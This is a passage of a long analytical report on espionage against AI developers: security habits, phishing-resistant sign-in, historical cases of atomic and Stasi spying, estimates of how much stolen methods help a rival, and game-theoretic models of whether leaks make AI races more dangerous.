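An employee can wipe a whiteboard or leave a company jacket at home without having to recognize a spy. These habits won't stop a determined intelligence service that already knows where she works, but they take little effort and make casual information gathering harder. Warnings about recruiters who use seduction or friendship may be most useful if they make staff willing to report an approach, even after they have said too much. An employee who expects sympathy is more likely to come forward before a recruiter can use her mistake against her.

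A company could test some of this by hiring people to approach consenting employees at conferences, then counting how many gave away protected information and how many reported the contact. Using seduction or feigned friendship in such a test would be much harder to justify.

### Sign-in methods that cannot be phished

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organization with limited money may do better to spend it on technical defences than on training. They recommend hardware security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, but their trial tested neither.

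A security key is a small device that holds a different secret for each website. At sign-in, the website sends a new random number, and the key signs it with the secret for the address the browser is visiting. A fake website has a different address, so the key gives it nothing that works on the real one. Passkeys work the same way on a phone or laptop. A six-digit code from a text message lacks this protection, because a deceived employee can type it into a fake website and the attacker can use it on the real one before it expires.

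Vigilance has to work for every employee on every message, whereas a security key still works after an employee has been fooled. In 2022, the internet company Cloudflare reported that attackers had sent text messages to at least 76 of its employees, three of whom entered their passwords on a false sign-in page. The attackers couldn't log in because they also needed the employees' security keys. Similar messages gave attackers access to systems at Twilio, another technology company. Cloudflare's experience is stronger evidence than a low click rate because the attackers failed even after deceiving employees. However, it is one case, and Cloudflare was describing its own defences.

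Security keys protect only the sign-in, and only if attackers have no easier way to get around the keys. An attacker may phone the help desk, claim to be an employee who has lost her key and ask for a replacement. If the help desk can issue one after asking a few personal questions, the attacker needs to deceive only the help desk. Malware on an employee's laptop can also take over a session after she has signed in.

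Security keys offer no protection against the people they are issued to. An impostor who gets through a job interview receives a key on her first day, and a bribed or threatened employee already has one. Keys also don't stop an honest employee from emailing a document to someone she believes is a colleague, or from explaining a training method to a stranger at a conference. They are therefore a better defence for model weights than for insights.

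## How much stolen knowledge helps a rival

An employee who explains a training method to a stranger harms her company only if a rival can use the method. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a stolen insight has helped an AI company. Historians and economists know more about older thefts, partly because some Soviet and East German intelligence files became available after the Cold War.

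### What the atomic spies passed on

The best-documented case is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. In *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Guive Assadi reports that spies sent the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. The most valuable part was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb.

A fission bomb has to bring together a critical mass, which is enough fissile material to start a chain reaction. The simplest design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so a core squeezed to twice its density needs a quarter as much material.

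Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, worked on implosion at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with a group of British scientists. According to *Spies*, a history page on Los Alamos, he gave sketches of the plutonium bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. Ted Hall, a physicist, walked into the Communist Party's New York office in October 1944. The Nuclear Museum says he then gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion.

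A US Energy Department history published by OSTI describes Hall's material as less detailed than Fuchs's but an important confirmation of it. Confirmation was valuable because the design might have been an FBI trap, and the leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed.

Other spies supplied more ordinary engineering. Russell McNutt passed on plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Alan Nunn May provided data on a Canadian reactor and 162 micrograms of uranium-235. David Greenglass, an army machinist, handed over a piece of the plutonium bomb's trigger. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists Oscar Seborer, an army technician, as the fourth spy among its wartime staff. His role became public only in 2019.

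Most of the atomic spies acted out of conviction. Hall told his Soviet contact that the Soviet Union should not have to face blackmail at a peace conference. Fuchs also volunteered. He later accepted money, which he said was to prove his loyalty. Payment made it harder for a spy to stop or confess, because it removed any doubt about what he was doing. Relatives also helped Fuchs, Greenglass and Seborer.

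Assadi thinks the penalties, which included death and decades in prison, deterred people who only wanted money. He expects money to matter more in AI, where the penalties are lower. Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year for stealing Google's files fits that expectation. Assadi also lists as possible motives nationalism and the belief that software should be open to all.

### Why nobody stopped them

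General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, particularly worried that Congress would discover its enormous budget and cut off the funding. After the war he told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other, shared the job of catching spies. Many of the best physicists sympathized with the Soviet Union, so the project would have lost much of its talent if it had excluded all of them.

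The people in charge of the Manhattan Project did not know that their security was failing. Aftergood (2014) quotes a page written in 1944 for the project's internal history, which claims that prompt action had prevented the passing of "any substantial amount" of information, although Fuchs was already spying by then.

American codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs and Hall by reading Soviet intelligence cables, in an operation called Venona. Fuchs confessed in January 1950. Hall admitted nothing when questioned, and the government let him go because it could not use the cables in court without revealing that it had read them.

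Assadi writes that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees were spies. At a company with 5,000 staff, the same share would be fewer than five people. He suggests that the spies achieved so much partly because a disproportionate number of them were high-ranking. The share of disloyal staff is therefore a poor guide to the damage they can do.

### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb, which would mean spying saved two or three years. Holloway thinks spying could have saved more time if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to the reports during the war. He also thinks Soviet scientists could use the reports only because their own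 work was so advanced.

Michael Gordin, another historian, is less sure that spying saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he describes how laboriously the Soviet scientists checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data, and he leaves open whether they would have been just as quick on their own. But he accepts that the data greatly reduced their uncertainty.

Assadi replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This seems right for a single design, but it doesn't show how many months the checking took. He treats Holloway's figure as an expert's guess rather than a calculation, and finds it plausible.

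Stolen knowledge could help a rival by reducing uncertainty, even if the rival finished on the same date. A programme that already knows a design works can put all its resources into building it rather than risk years on a failure. Assadi adds that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. If the bomb had come later, or Stalin had been less sure of getting it, the Korean War might have started later or not at all, though he had other reasons for agreeing.

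The spies' contribution to the Soviet bomb is hard to separate from that of the material the Americans published. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project. Soviet managers used it as a guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems and a textbook for thousands of engineers. Groves had approved its release because he thought the secrets that needed guarding were the advanced technical details. His critics thought a rival would save more time by learning the general outline, and Gordin considers them more right than wrong.

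An AI company can also reveal an idea by releasing a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. After the release, a thief gains little by stealing the general idea, but might still want to know which of the many ways to implement it had worked.

### What East Germany gained from the Stasi

A company can gain from stolen technology by degrees, whereas a bomb project either succeeds or fails. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) measures such gains across East German industry, using a database from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that happened to survive the fall of the Berlin Wall. The database records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants sent from the West between 1968 and 1989.

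Companies could order what they wanted. In November 1986 the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents on the 1-megabit memory chip and samples of it. Informants delivered material on the chip in 1988.

Glitz and Meyersson used keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to each item to assign the items to 16 industrial sectors. They then estimated each sector's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In their main test, they compared the amount of stolen information a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years. They controlled for patent applications, the initial productivity gap, lasting differences between sectors, and differences between periods.

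Sectors that received more information caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly. When the inflow rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical variation, the gap narrowed by about 7 per cent.

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had sent its spies to sectors that were going to catch up anyway. One test used the information predicted from informants already in place in 1970, whom the Stasi had recruited before later trends appeared. Another examined what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information also had no consistent relation to productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries, which had not received it.

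The overall benefit was modest. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. The 2017 paper estimates that without spying the ratio would have been about 3.1. By that estimate, two decades of espionage gave East Germany roughly four years of productivity growth at its average pace. The version published in the *American Economic Review*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), gives a higher estimate of the benefit. Without spying, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 per cent lower, compared with about 6 per cent in the earlier paper. The estimate more than doubled between versions, so it is evidently sensitive to how one models the data.

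Electronics, a fast-moving industry, received about two-thirds of the stolen items that could be matched to a sector. This enormous amount of theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany but did not stop it. West German electronics was 4.8 times as productive as East German electronics in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. The 2017 paper estimates that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without the stolen information.

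Most of what the Stasi's informants sent made little difference. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of the items, and it rated only 2.8 per cent of these "very valuable". Glitz and Meyersson found by far the largest effect for these top-rated items. But they also found an effect for items with low grades and none for those in between, so either the grading or the estimates must be partly unreliable.

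Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen information helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West German standards. They found no clear effect in the quarter of cases with the widest gaps. They suggest that engineers in the stronger sectors knew enough to use the information, and Holloway explains the Soviet success in the same way.

Theft also seems to have displaced domestic research. When the flow of stolen information rose by one standard deviation, East German companies later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, compared with an average of about 0.31. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure. She argues that secrecy clashed with the openness science needs, and that money spent on stealing technology could not be spent developing it. Glitz and Meyersson call the programme a success because productivity rose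 even after allowing for the lost patents. Both views could be right, since the records stop in 1989 and the harm from doing less domestic research may not appear until much later.

East Germany's spying cost so little that even a modest benefit would have made it attractive. The 2017 paper estimates the gain in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks. The last head of the country's foreign intelligence service put its annual operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks. The estimate of the gain is rough and the budget figure is one official's word, but the gap is so wide that a large error in either would not change the conclusion.

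### When the victim loses more than the thief gains

A thief may gain much less than the victim loses, though people often judge a theft by the victim's loss. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) studied 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American firms, about 80 per cent of them for China's benefit. They compared the targeted firms with others in the same industries and found that within five years, the targeted firms' revenue and research spending were roughly 40 per cent lower. In 38 other cases, the attempt failed and the firms suffered no such decline.

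Over ten years, American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60 per cent, but China's exports in those sectors showed no net gain. The comparison for China is shaky because Chinese exports rose in sectors where spying had failed, which suggests something else was affecting them. The paper is a draft and covers only cases that became public, and its authors call the export losses surprisingly large.

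Revenue losses were greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because a stolen technology soon goes out of date in an industry that keeps inventing new ones. AI companies spend heavily on research, so a single theft might hurt them less than it would hurt, say, a paint maker. A spy who stays in place could do more harm by continuing to supply the newest methods.

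### Stolen months as computing power

In AI, as in East German industry, the value of stolen knowledge depends on who receives it. A company that already has the chips, data and engineers to use a training recipe could gain a great deal from stealing one. A thief without them would gain little, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a thief could still sell the recipe to a richer rival or use it to fix one particular weakness.

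That gain can be roughly measured in computing power. Suppose that every year, better methods triple what a developer can get from the same chips. A rival whose methods are six months behind would then get 3^(6/12), or about 1.7, times as much from its chips by stealing all the leader's improvements. With 100,000 chips, it could train a model that would previously have required about 173,000.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, the 1.7-fold gain from six months of stolen methods equals roughly four months of growth in the leader's computing power. If export controls triple a Chinese company's computing costs, as Aschenbrenner guessed, the stolen methods would reduce its cost disadvantage from a factor of 3 to about 1.7.

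The threefold rate is rounded from the older estimate of 2.83 times a year for 2012 to 2023. Newer work has produced other figures and raised some doubt about what they mean.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that AI methods improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year. It uses a measure by METR, an organization that tests AI models, of the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The paper estimates how fast this length grows with computing power when the methods stay the same. It then calculates how much computing power would have had to grow to explain the actual trend, and attributes whatever the extra chips can't explain to better methods. Unlike the older estimate, this one includes improvements made after a model's main training. But the paper measured the effect of computing power on only two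 families of models, so it advises caution.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of progress in methods: a fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and a rise in capability on a fixed computing budget. The second is more useful for judging how much a theft would help a rival that can't buy more chips.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more serious challenge, arguing that much of the measured gain may come from larger training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the same period, and some methods may work better at a larger scale. If scale explained all the progress, six months of stolen secrets would give a rival no advantage, because it could get the same gain by running known methods on more chips. If scale explained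 half of the 2.83-fold annual gain, measured logarithmically, new ideas would contribute a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and six months of them would provide a 1.3-fold gain.

| Yearly gain from new methods | Basis | 3 months stolen | 6 months stolen | 12 months stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | Half of the older estimate, with scale explaining the rest | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 times | Older estimate: computing needs halve every eight months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
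| 3 times | RAND's rounded figure | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 3.5 times | METR's task lengths | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | Hypothetical, if progress became much faster | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

The last three columns give the factor by which the theft multiplies the rival's effective computing power. For six months of secrets, the published rates differ little, and the main uncertainty is how much of the progress comes from new ideas. Assadi makes the related point that spying matters more if AI advances through compact ideas than if it advances through scale.

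These figures assume that the rival gets everything and can use it at once. In practice, it would already know some of the leader's methods from published papers, open models and its own work. If it already knew half of the improvements, its gain at the threefold rate would be a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.7. If instead its engineers needed two months to get the stolen methods working, and would have made two months of progress on their own in that time, the gain would be four months, or a factor of about 1.4.

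Even the full gain would not make up for a very small cluster. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have the equivalent of 17 per cent after the theft. It might also benefit less from methods that help mainly at large scale, and could even discard a good one by mistake because it showed no advantage when tested on a small model.

The conversion also treats all months as equal, although one month may contain a breakthrough and the next nothing useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a rival would have gained by learning the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers published them. The rival could have made every language model it trained much more usable, but its advantage over other companies would have shrunk once the techniques were published. An American bomb design from 1945 was still valuable in 1949 because it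 still produced a working bomb, whereas a four-year-old training method is more likely to be public or obsolete.

### What the files leave out

A rival with a complete set of stolen documents may still lack the tacit knowledge to use them. The files record the settings a team chose, but often not why it chose them or what went wrong with the others. When a training run fails on the rival's own chips, which may differ from the original developer's, the rival needs someone who can recognize the cause.

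Research taste, which Assadi thinks is so hard to steal, is even less likely to be in the files. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says doctoral students acquire it by suggesting a problem and watching whether their adviser's face lights up or his attention drifts. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reports that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced students, who have better taste than beginners. It isn't known whether the best researchers at the leading company have a similar advantage over the best at its nearest rival. If the advantage is small, a lack of tacit knowledge will hinder a weak imitator much more than a close competitor.

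Hiring people can transfer knowledge that documents leave out. A researcher who changes employers can answer questions, spot mistakes in the copied system and teach new colleagues. Countries that wanted to catch up have often recruited people for this reason. According to a history quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, early American industrial spies went to Britain looking for both the new machines and skilled workers who could run and maintain them. Kao and Tadepalli write that the American chemical industry reached the technological frontier by hiring German chemists, and that the United States recruited hundreds of German scientists after the Second World War.

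A spy who flees to the country she worked for may be less useful than an ordinary recruit. Assadi says trust problems limited what the Soviet Union got from George Koval and Oscar Seborer after they left the United States. A company that hires someone openly has less reason to distrust her and can put her in charge of a team.

One hire does not replace a whole research group. She may know how to prepare training data but not how to keep thousands of chips working together. Her knowledge of current projects will soon be out of date, though her judgement should stay useful for longer. For a rival that already has strong engineers, a precise document may be more useful than another engineer, as it often was for the best East German firms. A rival far behind would probably gain more from people who could show its staff how to do the work.

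A spy could also try to capture tacit knowledge as people express it. Staff chat logs and recordings of research meetings may include arguments over failed experiments that never appear in a finished document. If AI systems take over more of the research, some of the skill that now exists only in researchers' heads may end up in model weights. A rival that obtained the stolen weights could then use the model in its own research.

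## Whether leaks and tighter security make a race more dangerous

A rival that catches up through theft may also change how the leader behaves. A company that is a year ahead can spend months testing a new model, but if its nearest competitor is only two weeks behind, each extra test may let that competitor overtake it. Some people therefore argue that theft makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the thief. Researchers have turned this argument into mathematical models of technology races. In these models, a leak makes the race more dangerous under some conditions, but under others it has no effect or even makes the race safer.

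### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

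A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When there are two teams and each knows the other's capability, the lead is the difference between their capabilities. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can hold back and let the leader win. The leader's AI then works with probability s. The laggard values a working AI built by the leader at 1 − e, so holding back is worth s(1 − e) to it.

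The laggard can also undercut the leader by taking fewer precautions. To win, it has to make up the whole lead, so its own safety must be just below s − lead. Because it values its own success at 1, undercutting is worth almost exactly s − lead. It therefore pays only when

s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the laggard no reason to undercut it. That level is the lead divided by the enmity, e, or 1, the maximum, if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

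With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard then gains nothing by cutting corners, since it would get 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by holding back and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 by undercutting the leader's safety. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If theft halves the lead to 0.2, the laggard still loses the race, but the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent.

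In this model, a theft does no harm if the remaining lead is at least as large as the enmity. At an enmity of 0.8, for example, halving a lead of 1.6 leaves 0.8, which is enough for complete safety. Each further loss of 0.1 adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

These leads are measured in units of safety, so we need to know how much time precautions take to convert them into months. If dropping every precaution would save a team ten months, a four-month lead counts as 0.4. If it would save two months, the same lead counts as 2, and the leader could still take every precaution after losing half of it. People who agree on how many months a theft saves can therefore disagree about whether it makes a race dangerous.

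Guive Assadi, whose study of atomic spying the previous section described, applies the model to espionage. He expects spying to shrink leads, increase enmity and give teams more information about each other, and concludes that it will probably make an AI catastrophe more likely. His evidence that spying increases enmity comes from 1946, when the discovery that Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have reduced the chance of international control of nuclear weapons.

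It isn't clear how much spying would add to enmity. Governments assume that others are spying on them, and even allies spy on each other. A state that already regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe can hardly become much more hostile. In the example with a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.4, a smaller drop than halving the lead would cause.

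Enmity matters more when we compare theft with voluntary sharing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging projects. If the leader gives away half of a 0.4 lead and enmity falls by half as a result, safety stays at 0.5. A thief who takes the same knowledge also halves the lead but probably makes the victim more hostile.

### What the teams know about each other

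Armstrong and colleagues also examine races in which teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en). A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1). Both safety levels are capped at 1.

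For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

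Complete ignorance is always safest, but no real company is that ignorant of its own progress, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison for spying. When skill dominates, knowing the rival's capability increases the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and such a team seldom wins. A team that also knows its rival's capability takes risks whenever the race is close, however capable both teams are.

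When enmity is low and cutting corners makes a large difference, knowing the rival's capability reduces the danger. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, this knowledge lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too sweeping.

In all these cases both teams have the same amount of information, but a successful spy gives one team an advantage that the other doesn't know about. We can extend the earlier example to cover this. Suppose µ is 1, enmity is 0.8, and the two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with each team keeping its own capability secret. The leader chooses safety of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, as it did before. The laggard then steals methods that raise its capability to 0.7, and the leader doesn't notice.

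If the laggard still knows only its own capability, it chooses safety of about 0.39 and loses, scoring 0.31 to the leader's 0.4. The leader has not sped up, so the chance of disaster is still 50 per cent. But if the spy also reports the leader's capability, the laggard can work out that it will win with safety just below 0.3. Winning that way is worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for holding back. It therefore cuts its precautions and wins, and the chance of disaster rises to just over 70 per cent. So a theft can make the race more dangerous even if the victim never finds out and never speeds up.

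### When a close race is safer

Assadi describes a more complex model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, in which enmity always increases risk but a very uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. A developer that is far behind and hostile to the leader may see extreme risks as its only chance of winning, whereas it could win without them if it were closer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader always chooses a safety level of 0.9 and that chance partly decides who finishes first. The laggard can be careful, with a safety level of 0.9, or reckless, with 0.4. In a close race, it wins 45 per cent of the time if it is careful and 60 per cent if it is reckless. If it is far behind, it wins 2 per cent of the time if it is careful and 25 per cent if it is reckless.

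At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard in a close race gets 0.45 on average from being careful and 0.28 from being reckless, so it is careful, and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. When it is far behind, it gets 0.11 on average from being careful and 0.17 from being reckless, so it abandons most of its precautions, and the chance of disaster rises to 22.5 per cent. A theft of knowledge that made the uneven race close would therefore more than halve the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard would be careful even when far behind, so the theft would bring no such benefit.

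Anthropic hopes that democracies will gain a commanding lead over China by 2028 and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a larger lead never reduces safety. But if Stafford and his colleagues are right, a commanding lead could make a hostile rival more reckless, especially if the rival thinks second place is worth nothing.

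Assadi thinks the hostility that spying causes would probably outweigh any benefit from narrowing the gap, but he doesn't calculate this. Leaving the trailing competitor far behind is least dangerous if it has little chance of winning even by being reckless, or if it would not much mind losing.

### What the models leave out

Real rivals can do more than choose how careful to be. A country that believed a competitor was about to build a decisive technology could attack the competitor's data centres, cut off its supplies or start a war. A company could lobby for regulation that hurts its rival more than itself. One reader of Assadi's essay objected that leaving out even one such move could make a model useless, and that some of these moves might be as dangerous as a badly built AI. The reader therefore doubted that the models show any need to prevent espionage.

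Assadi replied that such strong scepticism would rule out almost any prediction. But the reader objected only to relying on game theory alone, and history and interviews with officials might provide better evidence. The possibility of attack matters because a leader that is visibly far ahead may be the most likely target. A larger lead would then bring a danger that the formula leaves out.

The same reader raised a more specific difficulty. A leader can relax only if it knows that it leads. If every project were secret and nobody could spy, a cautious company that was ahead might assume that its rivals were just as advanced and spend as little time as possible on safety, so its lead would bring no benefit. In the table's secret-capability case, by contrast, teams weigh up all the rivals they might face and don't assume the worst.

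Assadi answers by distinguishing a project's methods from its achievements. A company could keep its methods secret while everyone knew roughly what its systems could do, so rivals would know the size of the lead without being able to copy the work. The reader then asked how to arrange honest and credible disclosure. Public tests of released models provide some disclosure, but the most capable systems may stay inside a company for months.

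The model also assumes that a leader uses as much of its lead as it can for safety. This is reasonable for a team that cares only about finishing first, because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real company may prefer to earn more by releasing a product earlier. If it would not have used its extra months for safety, losing them to theft does not reduce safety, so the value of security as a safety measure depends partly on how the leader uses its lead.

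Teams in the model also know how safe their systems are, but Kokotajlo expects real teams to misjudge this. A company that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than the formula predicts, even if nobody can steal its lead.

### Slowing down with a lead that can be stolen

The formula implies that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and spend more time on safety without being overtaken. That also depends on whether a rival could use the extra time to steal the leader's work.

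This problem became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI more reliably aligned. He also says the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing.

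His second step does depend on a lead that rivals can't easily take. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he accepts the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, says he wants to enlarge that lead through chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

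This is weaker than assuming that nobody can steal the lead. If chip controls slowed China enough, the United States could lose some secrets and still be ahead. The evaluators in his first step would be useful however big the lead was. His third step would depend mainly on whether each side could check that the other was keeping its promises.

Some arithmetic shows why theft matters to the second step. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Suppose American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Americans make six months' progress and the Chinese twelve, so the lead shrinks to about two weeks. If Chinese intelligence had copied everything at the start of the year, the theft would have brought China level, and the American slowdown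 would then have put it six months ahead.

However, Chinese companies might also slow down if American companies did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that much of China's progress comes from following American companies closely, through distillation, copying efficiency gains that others have already proved, reading researchers' blogs and stealing secrets. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow. It concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

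ChinaTalk makes a still more optimistic case for delaying releases while development continues. If distillation and similar methods save Chinese companies six months, holding back each new American model for another six months would set them back by about as much, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. But American companies would have to store each unreleased model for longer, and a thief could copy the weights without waiting for the release. Delay therefore makes weight security more important. A company that instead trained models more slowly would have fewer unreleased advances to steal.

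Stopping spies would not protect the American lead from every kind of copying. In July 2026, Amodei said distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*.

Even perfect security might not provide enough time for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". In response, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress. He concludes that this probably requires an international agreement, because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States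 resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. In that situation, theft would directly reduce the time available for safety work, but even without theft the United States would have only months for work that Lifland thinks needs years.

Tighter security also wouldn't remove a laggard's reason to race. A column in The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four scenarios, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the column, this scenario ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and restricting its chips doesn't have that effect. The column criticizes Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips but only one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. But tighter security and chip controls can reduce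 the laggard's chance of winning, even if it remains just as eager to race.

Measures that protect a lead can also increase enmity. In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's proposals "hostile" and said they contradicted his call for cooperation. Xiang was objecting to restrictions on chips, computing power and models. A company can secure its own servers without depriving China of anything it has a right to. Under the formula, protecting a lead may be worth some added hostility. If better security keeps the lead at 0.4 instead of letting it fall to 0.2, but raises enmity from 0.8 to 1, safety is 0.4 instead of 0.25. However, the formula doesn't count the agreements that hostility might prevent. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

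### Security as a reason to race

Better security may also make racing more attractive. Peter Jordan argues this in *Hot Take*, a forum post that compares two extremes. If anybody could steal any model, the company that trained it would gain no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone would pay for the training, except perhaps a philanthropist who wanted everybody to have AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, and that prospect would attract enormous investment. Jordan infers that each improvement in security gives companies and states more reason to race.

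He also points out a problem with this argument. States could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies at the time, so investors should have expected to lose most of the value of an AGI. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building one. Jordan could not explain this, or why companies spend money on open models that anyone can download.

Part of the explanation may be that investors care who steals the model. A foreign intelligence service that copied it could do great harm, but would probably not win over the company's American customers. Suppose a successful model would be worth $100 billion to its maker, and better security would reduce the chance of theft from 80 to 20 per cent. If theft by a competitor would cut that value to $40 billion, better security would raise the expected return from $52 billion to $88 billion. If theft by a foreign state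 would cut it only to $90 billion, the expected return would rise from $92 billion to $98 billion.

Companies already have some protection against competitors, including the threat of a lawsuit, and investors evidently think this is enough, so security against foreign intelligence services would do little to attract more private money. It could matter much more to a government, which may be willing to pay for a military advantage only if its enemies can't copy it. Jordan's argument is therefore stronger for a race between states than for one between companies.

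Political leaders already talk as if the winner will take everything. A column in The New Indian Express quotes President Trump saying that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. In the Leuven model, according to the column, a winner-take-all prize does more than any other value to reduce the range of situations in which an agreement makes sense for both sides. Better security would tend to confirm what these politicians believe about the prize. But if both countries are already racing about as hard as they can, as Kokotajlo thinks, a larger prize can't speed them up much.

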